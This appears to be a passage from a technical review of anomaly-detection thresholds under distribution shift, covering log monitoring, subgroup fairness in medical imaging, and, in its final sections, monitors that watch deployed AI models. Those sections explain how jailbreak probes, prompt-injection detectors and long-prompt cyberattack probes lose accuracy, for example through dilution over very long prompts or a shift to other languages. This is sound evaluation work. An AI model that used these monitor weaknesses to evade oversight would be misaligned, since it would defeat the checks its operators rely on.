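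Ahmed sets the threshold with conformal p-values from a separate set of normal windows, where α is the chosen false-alarm rate. Ahmed tested the method on three public logs. HDFS records operations on blocks of stored files, and BGL and Thunderbird are supercomputer logs, which Ahmed divided into one-hour and one-minute windows. Each pair in the table gives the measured false-alarm rate and then the detection rate.

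| Log | AUC | α = 1% | α = 5% | α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 0.999 | 1.0%, 100% | 4.1%, 100% | 9.8%, 100% |
| BGL | 0.699 | 0.6%, 49.0% | 3.8%, 76.0% | 8.0%, 76.7% |
| Thunderbird | 0.983 | 0.8%, 2.4% | 4.6%, 21.3% | 9.4%, 52.7% |

False-alarm rates stay at or below the chosen level on all three logs, but a higher AUC does not always come with a higher detection rate. At the 5% level, RankShift catches 76% of anomalous windows on BGL, where its AUC is poor, but only 21% on Thunderbird, where its AUC is nearly perfect. At the 1% level, it misses almost 98% of the anomalous windows on Thunderbird. Thunderbird has 1,440 one-minute windows a day, so the three levels would produce about 12, 66 and 135 false alarms a day on a healthy system.

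Ahmed attributes the gap to the AUC covering all thresholds and the detection rate only one strict threshold, but this explains only part of it. With an AUC of 0.983, the area above the ROC curve is 0.017, and the share of anomalies missed times the false-alarm rate cannot exceed that area. At a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, even a detection rate of zero would meet this limit, so the 2.4% is consistent with the AUC. At 9.4%, the detection rate would have to be at least 82%, but Ahmed measured 52.7%. Any ROC curve through the three Thunderbird points has an area of at most about 0.94.

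The AUC and the detection rates must therefore come from different ROC curves. For the AUC, Ahmed built the reference set from normal windows in the first half of the log and tested on the whole second half. For the alarm rates, Ahmed used only normal windows from the second half, split at random into reference, calibration and test sets. Changing the reference set changes every score, so the table combines two versions of the detector. The same mismatch appears on BGL, where a curve through the three measured points must have an area of at least 0.75, well above the published 0.699.

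Natural drift also lowered the AUC on BGL, from 0.923 with a random split of the log to 0.699 with the older reference. Ahmed attributes the decline to the age of the reference and advises operators to refresh both the reference and the calibration scores when normal behaviour changes permanently.

The false-alarm rates cannot show what happens without a refresh, because the random division makes the calibration and test windows exchangeable. Conformal theory predicts rates at or below α in that case, and the experiment confirms it. An administrator who calibrated on the first half of the BGL log and left the threshold alone would want to know the false-alarm rate in the second half, where the same ageing cut the AUC by 22 points. This rate could be measured on the same logs, which keep their time order and are labelled throughout.

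## One threshold for everyone or one per subgroup

Operators often have information about an input besides its anomaly score, such as a motor's speed setting or a patient's age and sex. DCASE withholds such labels from its participants, but an operator who has them can set either one threshold for all inputs or one for each subgroup. When the subgroups are groups of people, the choice also raises legal and moral questions.

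### How a changing mix moves the false-alarm rate

In the earlier Gaussian example, where subgroup B's scores are 1.5 higher than subgroup A's, a shared threshold of 2.33 gives about 1% false alarms in A and about 20% in B. The overall false-alarm rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the normal inputs.

| Share of A / share of B | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds, each set for 2.9% |
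|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 50% / 50% | 10.5% | 2.9% |
| 10% / 90% | 18.1% | 2.9% |

With a shared threshold, moving from a 90/10 mix to a 50/50 mix raises the false alarms on a continuously recorded machine from about 10 to 38 an hour, even though the sound of each subgroup stays the same. An engineer who watches only the total might look for a broken sensor. The change in the overall false-alarm rate equals the change in B's share times the difference between the subgroups' rates (0.4 × 19 = 7.6 points), so a shift in the mix leaves the overall rate constant only if the subgroups' rates are equal.

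Separate thresholds also catch more faults overall at the 90/10 mix. In the Gaussian example, the shared threshold catches 37% of faults in A and 88% in B, or 42% overall if both have the same fault rate. Setting each subgroup's threshold to give 2.9% false alarms catches 54% in both, but subgroup B loses over a third of its detections.

### A detector for each subgroup

Keevers (2020) argues for separate thresholds in *Uniform Calibration of Anomaly Detectors with Multiple Sub-Classes for Robust Performance*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DST-Group-TR-3765). In one example, 97% of normal inputs centre on 0 and 3% centre on 8, both with a standard deviation of 1. A single detector that flags the least common 5% of values has the intended overall false-alarm rate, but it flags nearly every input from the small subgroup. Those inputs account for about three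 of the five percentage points, so the large subgroup has a false-alarm rate of only about 2%.

Keevers instead trains one detector per subgroup and sets each threshold for the same false-alarm rate α, using normal data from that subgroup alone. The combined system raises an alarm only if every detector does:

δ(x) = δ₁(x) · δ₂(x) · … · δₙ(x)

Here δᵢ(x) is 1 if the detector for subgroup i raises an alarm and 0 if it does not. A normal input from subgroup i can trigger the combined alarm only if subgroup i's detector raises an alarm, which happens with probability α. This holds for every subgroup, so the combined false-alarm rate is at most α whatever the mix of subgroups. The engineer needs subgroup labels for the training and calibration data but not for new inputs, whereas group-wise conformal calibration needs them for both.

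Keevers tested this on simulated data with two normal subgroups. When one subgroup's share of the test data fell below 10%, the single detector's false-alarm rate was more than twice the intended rate. The combined detector's rate barely changed and stayed below the intended rate.

The drawback is that the system misses an anomaly if any one detector classifies it as normal. Keevers trained a small autoencoder on each of the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, with thresholds set for 20% false alarms. Removing one digit's detector made that digit an anomaly for the other nine. The nine remaining detectors unanimously flagged 77% to 91% of the images for seven of the digits, but only 29% of nines, 24% of sevens and 1% of ones. The detector for eights, for example, flagged just 2% of ones. Adding a subgroup can therefore make the system miss a whole class of faults.

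If the operator does know the subgroup of a new input, only that subgroup's detector has to raise an alarm, so a fault at one motor speed cannot pass because it resembles healthy sound at another. The false-alarm rate is still α in every subgroup, provided the subgroup labels are right.

### Reasons to keep a single threshold

*(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (Meissen, Breuer and colleagues, 2024) studies detectors trained on healthy chest X-rays and argues that hospitals often cannot use separate thresholds. A patient's group may be unavailable, for instance in a retrospective study. Each added attribute also multiplies the number of thresholds and leaves less data for each one. Two sexes, four age bands and four racial groups make 32 combinations, so 1,000 healthy images spread evenly would leave 31 for each. By the conformal arithmetic used earlier, no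 alarm level below about 3% would be possible, and a threshold aimed at 10% would typically be off by five percentage points.

Group labels can also be wrong, because people may misreport their group for fear of disclosure or discrimination (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024, *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*). In the Gaussian example, with separate thresholds set for 10% false alarms, a healthy member of B recorded as A has a 59% chance of a false alarm. If 5% of B's members are mislabelled this way, B's false-alarm rate rises from 10% to about 12%. An anomalous member of A recorded as B has a 22% chance of detection, compared with 76% under the correct label.

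A new subgroup has no threshold of its own until someone collects normal data from it. Keevers's combined detector can still classify inputs from that subgroup, but it will probably raise an alarm unless the subgroup resembles an old one. A shared threshold can also be applied, but its false-alarm rate on the new subgroup is not guaranteed.

When the subjects are people, separate thresholds may also be unlawful. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Some people object on moral grounds that two people with the same score would get different verdicts because of their group. Defenders of separate thresholds reply that the same score means different things in different groups if one group's healthy members score higher. The moral objection doesn't apply to machines, so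 for them the choice depends on labels and sample sizes.

An operator who does not know each person's group can still estimate whether a shared threshold treats groups differently. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) replaces the label with a probability. The estimated rate for group j is

μ[j] = Σᵢ Pr(i in j) · (1 if person i got a false alarm, otherwise 0) / Σᵢ Pr(i in j)

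The denominator counts everyone in the group, including true anomalies, so the result is slightly lower than the false-alarm rate if anomalies are rare. Uncertain group labels also make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have rates of 1% and 20%, and the operator can place each person in the right group with only 80% probability. If alarms depend only on a person's true group, the formula gives about 7% and 14%, a gap of 7 points instead of 19.

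### Measured gaps between groups of people

*Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection* (Zhang and Davidson, 2020) examined Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal examples close to a fixed centre and uses the squared distance from that centre as the anomaly score. In one test, the network was trained on 20,000 celebrity photographs labelled as attractive, and faces labelled as plain counted as anomalies. The labels are subjective, and the test set had equal numbers of men and women in each category. At a threshold that flagged half the photographs, the detector flagged about 57% of the men and 43% of the women.

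Zhang and Davidson divide the lower flag rate by the higher one, which gives 0.75 here, and compare the result with the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Their remedy, Deep Fair SVDD, resembles the gradient reversal that Guan and colleagues applied to machine sound. A second network tries to guess a person's group from the first network's output, and the first network learns to prevent this by minimizing

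L_SVDD − λ · L_D

where L_SVDD measures how far normal examples lie from the centre, L_D is the second network's error, and λ sets the balance between them. On the faces, the flag rates became 51% and 49%. The ratio exceeded 0.8 on all four datasets, usually with a small loss of AUC.

This method needs group labels only during training, and the operator can keep one threshold. But the ratio counts correct alarms as well as false ones, so equal flag rates do not mean equal false-alarm rates if a fault is more common in one group. Other work avoids the threshold. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025), for example, judges fairness between age groups by comparing the AUC for each group. An offset between the groups' scores would not change these AUCs.

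Meissen and colleagues use a measure that does respond to an offset between groups. Their subgroup AUC takes the false alarms from one group and the detections from everyone, which is how DCASE computes its AUC for each domain. They trained detectors on healthy X-rays from three US hospitals, varying each group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total constant. The subgroup AUC rose almost linearly with the group's share, by about 0.05 for men and 0.09 for women over the full range. With equal numbers of men and women in training, the detectors still did significantly better for men in all three hospitals, so balanced data doesn't remove the need to check each group.

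#### Healthy brains at a fixed threshold

Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained detectors on nearly 3,000 brain scans of healthy people. They chose each threshold on about 92 validation scans with tumours, strokes and other lesions, so that the flagged areas matched the lesions as well as possible. To measure false alarms, they then applied the fixed thresholds to scans of healthy people outside the training set.

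The table shows the share of healthy voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) that five of the detectors flagged. The columns for men and women come from one study of 725 people. The last two columns come from scans on 1.5-tesla machines, which were rare in the training data, and from a dataset similar to the training data.

| Detector | Men | Women | 1.5-tesla scans | Scans like the training data |
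|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAE | 1.05% | 0.60% | 1.44% | 0.22% |
| Reverse Distillation | 2.20% | 1.24% | 7.95% | 1.29% |
| UniAD | 4.95% | 3.16% | 1.12% | 0.66% |
| PatchCore | 0.17% | 0.11% | 1.84% | 0.03% |
| Disyre | 0.14% | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.04% |

Every detector flagged a larger share of the brain in men than in women, and the share rose with age. Frotscher and colleagues attribute the age effect to normal brain changes that the detectors flag as disease. In a brain of a million voxels, FAE would wrongly flag about 10,500 voxels in the average man and 6,000 in the average woman. These figures measure how much of a healthy brain a detector flags, so they don't show how many healthy people a clinic would call back.

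For four of the five detectors, the ratio between the two scan collections is clearly larger than the ratio between the sexes. For UniAD, the two ratios are nearly the same (1.7 and 1.6). For PatchCore, the rates in the two collections differ more than fiftyfold, though the collections may differ in their people as well as their scanners. With most of these detectors, a hospital that set separate thresholds for men and women but shared them across scanners would correct only the smaller difference. Frotscher and colleagues suggest thresholds that depend on scanner, protocol or demographic group, but did not test any.

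#### Chest X-rays in two hospitals

The largest study of the question used classifiers trained on labelled diseases, which have the same threshold problem as one-class detectors. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, each with one threshold set to catch 80% of diseased validation images. In one hospital, the median gap in false-alarm rate between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points, and the gap was statistically significant for 107 models. In the other, the median was 6 points, and the gap was significant for 54 models. No model had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups within either hospital.

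This suggests that the problem lies more in the threshold than in the ranking. It doesn't prove that the AUCs are equal, because in the first hospital the test could typically detect only AUC gaps above about 0.08, and the median observed gap was 0.06. For age groups, the AUCs differed significantly in 64 models, so a new threshold would not be enough for those models.

Some of the 12 points would appear even if the models treated all groups alike, because the best and worst of several noisy rates always differ. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate this part at about 4 points. They also show how easily a study can mistake noise for bias. When they shuffled the race labels among patients, a test that treated each image as independent found a significant gap in false alarms 52% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that resampled whole patients. Several X-rays of one patient give little information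 about other patients, and the same is true of photographs of one product.

Retraining barely changed the gaps. The median difference was about 9 or 10 points whether the underlying network had been trained on public data or racially balanced data, or had random weights. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore recommend checking the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test separate thresholds.

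#### Stricter thresholds and wider ratios

Raising a shared threshold reduces false alarms for every group, but it can increase the ratio between the groups' false-alarm rates. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows this with census records and a screening rule that flags a record when at least m of its attributes match. The group with the most matches averaged 3.68, and the group with the fewest averaged 1.49. At m = 3, their false-alarm rates were 69.6% and 16.9%, a ratio of about 4. At m = 7, the rates were 7.7% and about 0.1%, a ratio of 107.

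The absolute gap shrank from 53 points to under 8, so the two measures of inequality move in opposite directions. The same happens in the Gaussian example, where the ratio of false-alarm rates rises from about 9 at a threshold of 1.645 to 20 at 2.33. When an operator tightens the threshold to reduce false alarms for everyone, nearly all the remaining ones fall on one group.

### Equal false alarms or equal detections

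Each group's threshold is a single number, so it can set only one of that group's error rates to a chosen value. Suppose there are two groups, A and B. Anomalies score 2 on average in both, while healthy members average 0 in A and 1 in B, all with a standard deviation of 1. B might be older patients, whose scans look somewhat unusual even when healthy.

| Thresholds | False alarms, A | False alarms, B | Detections, A | Detections, B |
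|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 for both | 10% | 39% | 76% | 76% |
| 1.28 for A, 2.28 for B | 10% | 10% | 76% | 39% |

The shared threshold equalizes detection rates but gives B more false alarms than A. Separate thresholds give equal false-alarm rates but leave most of B's anomalies undetected. With this detector, the operator could make both rates equal only by making the system worse for A, for instance by ignoring some of A's alarms at random. A detector that better separates B's anomalies from its normal data is the only remedy that makes neither group worse off.

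The conflict disappears if the two groups' scores differ only by a constant. Among patients under 40 in one hospital studied by Lotfinia and colleagues, the median false-alarm and detection rates were 13% and 50% for Hispanic or Latino patients, and 28% and 70% for White patients. Under a Gaussian model, the mean scores of healthy and diseased images are about 1.1 standard deviations apart in both groups. If these medians are representative, a lower threshold for the Hispanic or Latino patients would bring both of their rates close to those of the White patients.

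Equalizing both error rates can still change what an alarm means. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with an identity that Chouldechova published in 2017:

false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) · (1 − precision) / precision · detection rate

where p is the share of the group that is truly positive. The published rates imply that p is about 50% in group A and 30% in group B. At a shared threshold of 0.50, precision is similar in the two groups (73% and 69%), but the false-alarm rates are 27% and 9% and the detection rates are 72% and 47%. Lowering B's threshold to 0.30 gives it a false-alarm rate of 27% and a detection rate of 73%, almost the same as A's. By the identity, B's precision then falls to about 54%. An alarm about a member of B is now right only a little more often than a coin toss, while an alarm about a member of A is right nearly three times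 in four.

Which rate should be equal across groups depends on what happens after an alarm. The same work suggests that equal detection rates may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look. Equal false-alarm rates matter more when the decision is whether to detain someone, because each false alarm means detaining a person who would not have offended. A doctor who reads the score directly needs the same score to mean the same probability of disease in every group.

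The operator of a one-class detector usually has only normal data, and so can equalize false-alarm rates across subgroups but cannot measure detection rates to equalize them instead.

### Borrowing the share of anomalies from a related machine

Companies that monitor hundreds of similar machines also face the small-sample problem, because labelling enough data to set a threshold for each machine takes too long. *Transferring the Contamination Factor between Anomaly Detection Domains by Shape Similarity* (Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis, 2022) addresses this for unlabelled data that already contains some anomalies. Its method, TRADE, estimates a new machine's contamination factor, the share of anomalies in its data, from a related machine where the factor is known. An operator can then set the threshold so that the same share of the new machine's inputs scores above it.

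1. The program trains the same type of detector separately on each machine's data and rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. On the source machine, it sets the threshold at the point where the known share of anomalies lies above it. It keeps the scores below that point, which should be normal, and stretches them to run from 0 to 1 again.
3. On the target machine, it tries different thresholds and treats the scores below each one in the same way. It picks the threshold at which the stretched distribution looks most like the source's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.
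4. The share of target inputs above that threshold is the estimated contamination factor.

In an invented example, the density of the source's normal scores falls linearly from a peak at 0 to zero at 0.4, and the 5% of inputs that score above 0.4 are anomalies. The target's normal scores have the same triangular shape but extend to 0.6, and the 12% of inputs above that are anomalies. TRADE finds all of them by setting the target's threshold at 0.6, where the scores below the threshold have the same shape as the source's normal scores. Using the source's threshold of 0.4 would raise false alarms on 11% of the target's normal inputs. Flagging the top 5% of target inputs, as in the source, would catch at most 5 of every 12 anomalies.

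The method assumes that normal scores have the same shape on both machines, apart from stretching. Perini and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the estimate converges to the true share of anomalies given enough target data. If the target's healthy behaviour is more variable, with a longer tail of high scores, the method may count part of that tail as anomalies. The shape must also be distinctive, because if normal scores were spread evenly, every cut among them would give the same flat shape and the method could not identify where they end.

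Perini and colleagues tested TRADE on 206 pairs of datasets, covering water use in shops, ice on wind-turbine blades and attacks on internet-connected devices. The table compares TRADE with two simpler ways of using the source machine.

| Method | Average error in the share of anomalies | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| TRADE | 6.0 points | 0.32 |
| Copy the source's share of anomalies | 7.5 points | 0.29 |
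| Carry over the source's threshold | 11.2 points | 0.27 |

Carrying over the threshold did worst, as one would expect if related machines' scores differ in scale. TRADE's advantage over copying the share is modest, with a lower error on 139 of the 206 pairs and a higher one on 63. An average error of 6 percentage points is also large when anomalies are rare. On a machine where 1% of inputs are anomalous, an estimate 6 points too high would lead to seven inputs being flagged for every real anomaly.

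The experiments on internet-connected devices fixed the target's share at 1% and varied the source's from 3% to 25%. TRADE's lead over copying grew as the two shares moved apart, but at the largest gaps it did worse than two methods that use only the target's scores.

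## Monitors that watch deployed AI models

A company that runs an image classifier or a chatbot has much the same problem as the engineer with the motor. It wants an alarm when an input falls outside what the model handles safely, but it has many ordinary inputs and few bad ones, and its users, cameras and software keep changing. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors flag inputs unlike the model's training data. Other monitors look for harmful requests, and most of these are not one-class detectors because they learn from labelled bad examples. For both kinds, the false-alarm rate depends only on the scores of normal inputs, so a shift can make the threshold wrong.

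### Image classifiers and the 95% rule

An image classifier computes a number called a logit for each class it knows and picks the class with the highest one. Many OOD detectors use the highest logit with its sign reversed as the anomaly score, so a hesitant classifier gives a high score. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also use the energy score, which in its simplest form is

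S(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

where ℓⱼ is the logit of class j. An image with logits of 10, 2 and 1 scores −10.0, and one with logits of 3, 3 and 3 scores −4.1, so the second looks more unusual. Neither score learns anything from unfamiliar images.

Engineers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, giving a 5% false-alarm rate. The usual benchmark figure, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), is then the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. "Positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is a missed anomaly. Other studies count unfamiliar inputs as positives, so their FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. A detector that guesses at random gets 95% under both definitions.

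Under either definition, the benchmark sets the threshold from the test data's own scores. FPR95 therefore cannot show whether a threshold set earlier still works after a harmless change, such as a new camera. In the Gaussian example with an offset of 1.5, FPR95 is 36% in both the source and target domains, yet a threshold set for 5% false alarms in the source domain raises false alarms on 44% of normal target inputs.

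Full-spectrum benchmarks come closer because they count harmlessly altered images as familiar, as well as ordinary ones. If half the familiar images in the Gaussian example come from the target domain and the unfamiliar images' scores centre on 2, the threshold for 5% false alarms overall is 2.80, and the share of unfamiliar images that pass rises from 36% to 79%. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares standard methods on such a benchmark. Each figure in the table is an average over five sets of unfamiliar images.

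| Method | AUC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 63.4% | 77.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 61.0% | 77.8% |
| OpenGAN | 53.5% | 88.7% |
| Ensemble of Mahalanobis distances | 47.1% | 92.4% |
| Guessing | 50% | 95% |

All four perform close to chance. The averages don't separate the weakness caused by altered familiar images scoring too high from the weakness that was already there. The altered images also help set the threshold φ, so the benchmark still doesn't fix it in advance. A direct test would set φ on ordinary images and count false alarms on altered ones, as Thai and Nguyen did with factory photographs.

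Some newer methods track the shift during testing. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) presents DART, which does this with a pair of prototypes, or reference points. On altered images, DART had an average FPR95 of 38.9%, compared with 85.4% for MSP, which scores an image by the classifier's highest class probability. Their AUCs were 81.3% and 63.4%, respectively. As with adaptive detectors for sensor streams, the operator has to trust that the prototypes follow the harmless change and not the anomalies.

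Researchers disagree about whether an altered image should count as familiar. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a detector should flag such changes because they can make the classifier unreliable. The disagreement resembles the one over gearbox voltage in the machine-sound data. An alarm is useful if the classifier misidentifies objects with the new camera, and otherwise it wastes someone's time. An operator can measure the classifier's accuracy on a given camera to decide whether an alarm is warranted, but a benchmark's designers have to choose one answer for all cases.

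### A threshold for each predicted class

Guarrera and colleagues studied a shift that changes how often each class appears but not the images themselves. Some classes have higher logits than others, so a single threshold gives them different false-alarm rates, and the overall rate depends on the mix of classes, as it does with subgroups. The researchers simulated thousands of random changes in the mix for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The false-alarm rate spread further from 5% as the mix moved further from the original. The typical deviation was only about one percentage point, but the researchers note that this can mean many extra alarms when nearly all inputs are normal.

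The proposed remedy is a separate threshold for each class, set to give 5% false alarms on validation images of that class. The detector applies the threshold for the class the classifier predicts. This avoids the main objection to subgroup thresholds, that nobody knows the subgroup of a new input, because the classifier labels every image. The method works with any score and needs no access to the classifier's internals.

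The method assumes that images within each class look the same as before. A new camera breaks that assumption and may also cause wrong predictions, so the method applies the wrong threshold to familiar images. Small classes also have few validation images for setting their thresholds.

### Testing a batch of inputs at once

A monitor can also test whether a whole batch of inputs differs from normal. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. (*USAD*'s method shares only its name with the sensor-stream detector USAD.) For a reference set of clean images and a batch of new ones, the method extracts the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. It then compares how widely the two sets' features spread and how they vary when it adds random noise to the images.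 The test statistic is a weighted combination of the two differences.

To set the threshold, the program pools both sets, randomly splits the images into a new "reference" and a new "batch", and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this many times and takes the value that only a fraction α of the results exceed. If the batch is clean and comes from the same conditions as the reference, reshuffling makes no systematic difference, so the false-alarm rate is at most α. The program computes a new threshold for every batch, so the operator carries the reference set, rather than a threshold, from one condition to another.

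Older tests of this kind mostly compare averages with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and they need large batches. In one experiment, such a test detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues' method detected nearly all batches of ten when the attacker could change each image by 4/255.

The test checks for any difference in the features it measures, and Zhou and colleagues warn that harmless shifts may trigger it too. If a new camera changed the spread of clean images' features, clean batches would differ from the old reference set and could raise alarms at a rate far above α. An operator could restore the guarantee with a reference set from the new condition, but would have to collect those images and know they are clean.

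Drift in user traffic can trigger batch tests in the same way. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines monitors that compare a week of user traffic with earlier weeks. With thresholds set on early weeks for 1% false alarms, the monitors flagged 12% of later harmless weeks, because those weeks contained more extreme users and overall traffic had drifted. Ahmed's RankShift stayed close to its chosen false-alarm rates on computer logs, but its calibration and test windows came from the same period.

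Shuffling individual accounts to imitate normal weeks did not help because it destroyed the clusters and trends that real weeks contain. Resampling whole past weeks, each measured against its own earlier reference, worked better, but only one test met the 1% false alarm target, with a rate of 0.7%. An MMD test had a rate of 11.6% and a test of traffic volume 14.2%. Each week counts as one observation however many queries it contains, as each product or patient did in the earlier studies.

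### New users and new languages

Most monitors on language models judge one prompt or conversation at a time. Many are activation probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations (the numbers in its hidden layers) as input. They need little extra compute because the model already computes the activations while reading the prompt.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether thresholds for monitors carry over from tidy data to real users. The monitors look for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. One of them, MTK, ranks a prompt among 800 harmless and 800 malicious example prompts in each layer of the model. It passes the ranks to an isolation forest, an algorithm that scores points by how easily random cuts separate them from the rest. MTK is not a one-class detector because it relies on malicious examples.

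The researchers set the threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts typed by real users. MTK's false-alarm rate was 24% on Llama-2, 12% on Llama-3, 27% on Mistral and 25% on Vicuna. A 5% rate estimated from 200 prompts has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so small samples cannot explain the excess. An ordinary linear probe trained on the same labelled examples had a 20% false-alarm rate on Llama-2.

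At the Dolly threshold, MTK detected 96.5% of the jailbreaks aimed at Llama-2, averaged over twelve attack families, partly because the threshold was low enough to flag a quarter of harmless users. Recalibrating on real prompts reduced false alarms and revealed that some attack families had a high AUC but a low detection rate. Evaluating the monitor only on tidy prompts would have overstated both its selectivity and its sensitivity.

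Specialized text can cause the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, or instructions hidden in material that a model reads. It reports that on legal documents the detectors catch nearly all injections but have a higher false-alarm rate, so they block more legitimate requests.

#### A one-class monitor in fourteen languages

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a one-class monitor trained on about 40,000 safe English prompts and no harmful ones. Three text-embedding models each convert a prompt into a list of numbers. For each list, T3 takes four measurements of the prompt's position relative to its nearest safe neighbours. A one-class model of the resulting twelve values gives the anomaly score.

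On a benchmark of toxic text, one version of T3 had an AUC between 0.977 and 0.982 in each of 14 languages, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that it needs no calibration for each language. These AUCs do not support that conclusion, because the safe prompts in every comparison came from the held-out part of the same safe corpus. For Korean, the AUC compares toxic Korean with safe English. This matches the cell in the earlier two-by-two table with normal inputs from the source and anomalies from the target, where the AUC rises to 0.99 when an offset makes a shared threshold useless. A monitor that flagged every Korean sentence would do very well on this test. Supporting the conclusion would require measuring the false-alarm rate on harmless Korean at a threshold set on English.

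Results on harmful requests phrased like ordinary questions suggest that T3 responds partly to style. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts sound alike, the same version had an AUC of 0.58. T3 also raised more false alarms on harmless prompts that sound risky. At thresholds that caught 95% of harmful prompts, its two versions flagged 22% and 25% of these harmless prompts.

Studies that apply one fixed threshold to several languages find large differences in detection rates. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that detection fell by 15% to 25% on non-English prompts. A larger run with one model, though still with only 37 English and about 45 translated prompts, found drops of about 20 percentage points in Mandarin and 8 in Arabic. The classifier could be giving all non-English prompts lower scores or separating harmful from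 harmless ones less well, and detection rates alone do not show which.

Text classifiers that use a threshold to decide whether to answer or pass a case to a person are not anomaly detectors, but they face the same difficulty when a threshold tuned in one language is applied to others. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), a threshold was chosen to keep errors below 5% in English. With that threshold, error rates exceeded 5% in 12 of 51 languages on one dataset, reaching 11% in Albanian, and in all 15 languages on another. Using a separate threshold for each language did not solve the problem on the second dataset. Only three languages had a threshold that met the limit on tuning data, and all three exceeded it on new data.

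Separate thresholds also show how much labeling will be left to people in each language. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) set a threshold for each language that would give 90% reliability. To reach that reliability on Somali news, the system had to pass 43% of the articles to people, whereas with a pooled threshold it passed on less than 10%. For tweets in Oromo, which the model had never seen, the system labeled 9% on its own with the pooled threshold. Only a third of those labels were right, which is no better than chance with three possible labels.

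### Longer conversations

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published by Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, using labelled attacks and harmless prompts of ordinary length. They chose each threshold on short validation prompts by minimizing a weighted error in which false alarms on everyday traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. They then applied the thresholds unchanged to prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words), made by surrounding a request with computer code.

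| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Long attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 12% |
| Highest point of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 98% |
| Highest token, after training with attention | 1.9% | 44% | 100% |
| Highest token, trained that way, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82% | 100% |
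| Highest attention-weighted window of ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 97% |

In an average over 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens has a weight of 1/9,000, so attacks and harmless prompts get nearly the same score. Using the maximum token score instead causes false alarms on long prompts, because more tokens give more chances of a high value. If each harmless token exceeds the threshold φ with probability 1 in 100,000, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens raises a false alarm 1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens almost every time. Real token scores depend on each other, which probably explains why the measured false-alarm rates were 44% and 82% rather than nearly 100%.

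An operator counting alarms would not notice that the averaging probes had failed, because their false-alarm rates were even lower on long prompts than on short ones.

Kramár and colleagues fixed most of this by averaging within short windows and then taking the highest average (last row). Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, with 1.2% false alarms and 99% detection, but it took 22 times the resources. Operators always know a prompt's length, so for probes that use a maximum, they could remedy the problem with fewer resources by setting a separate threshold for long prompts. The published error rates are not enough to determine how many attacks those probes would still catch.

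Like long conversations, harmless cybersecurity discussions that run over several turns are a difficult test. The moving-average probe flagged 75% of these discussions and the window probe flagged 11%. The published rates are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests 61 test conversations, so the window probe's true rate could plausibly be anything from 5% to 22%.

### Agents and repeated checks

AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, give a monitor many chances to raise an alarm during one task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) evaluated probes trained on labelled outcomes, with each threshold locked before testing. On a set of high-stakes requests, the best monitor had an AUC of 0.957. With its threshold set for a false-alarm rate below 5%, it detected 64% of cases and had a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. A second monitor, which predicted whether a model would refuse a request,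 had an AUC of 0.935, detected 72% of cases and had a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. Both thresholds were stricter than necessary because Gao required 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 5%.

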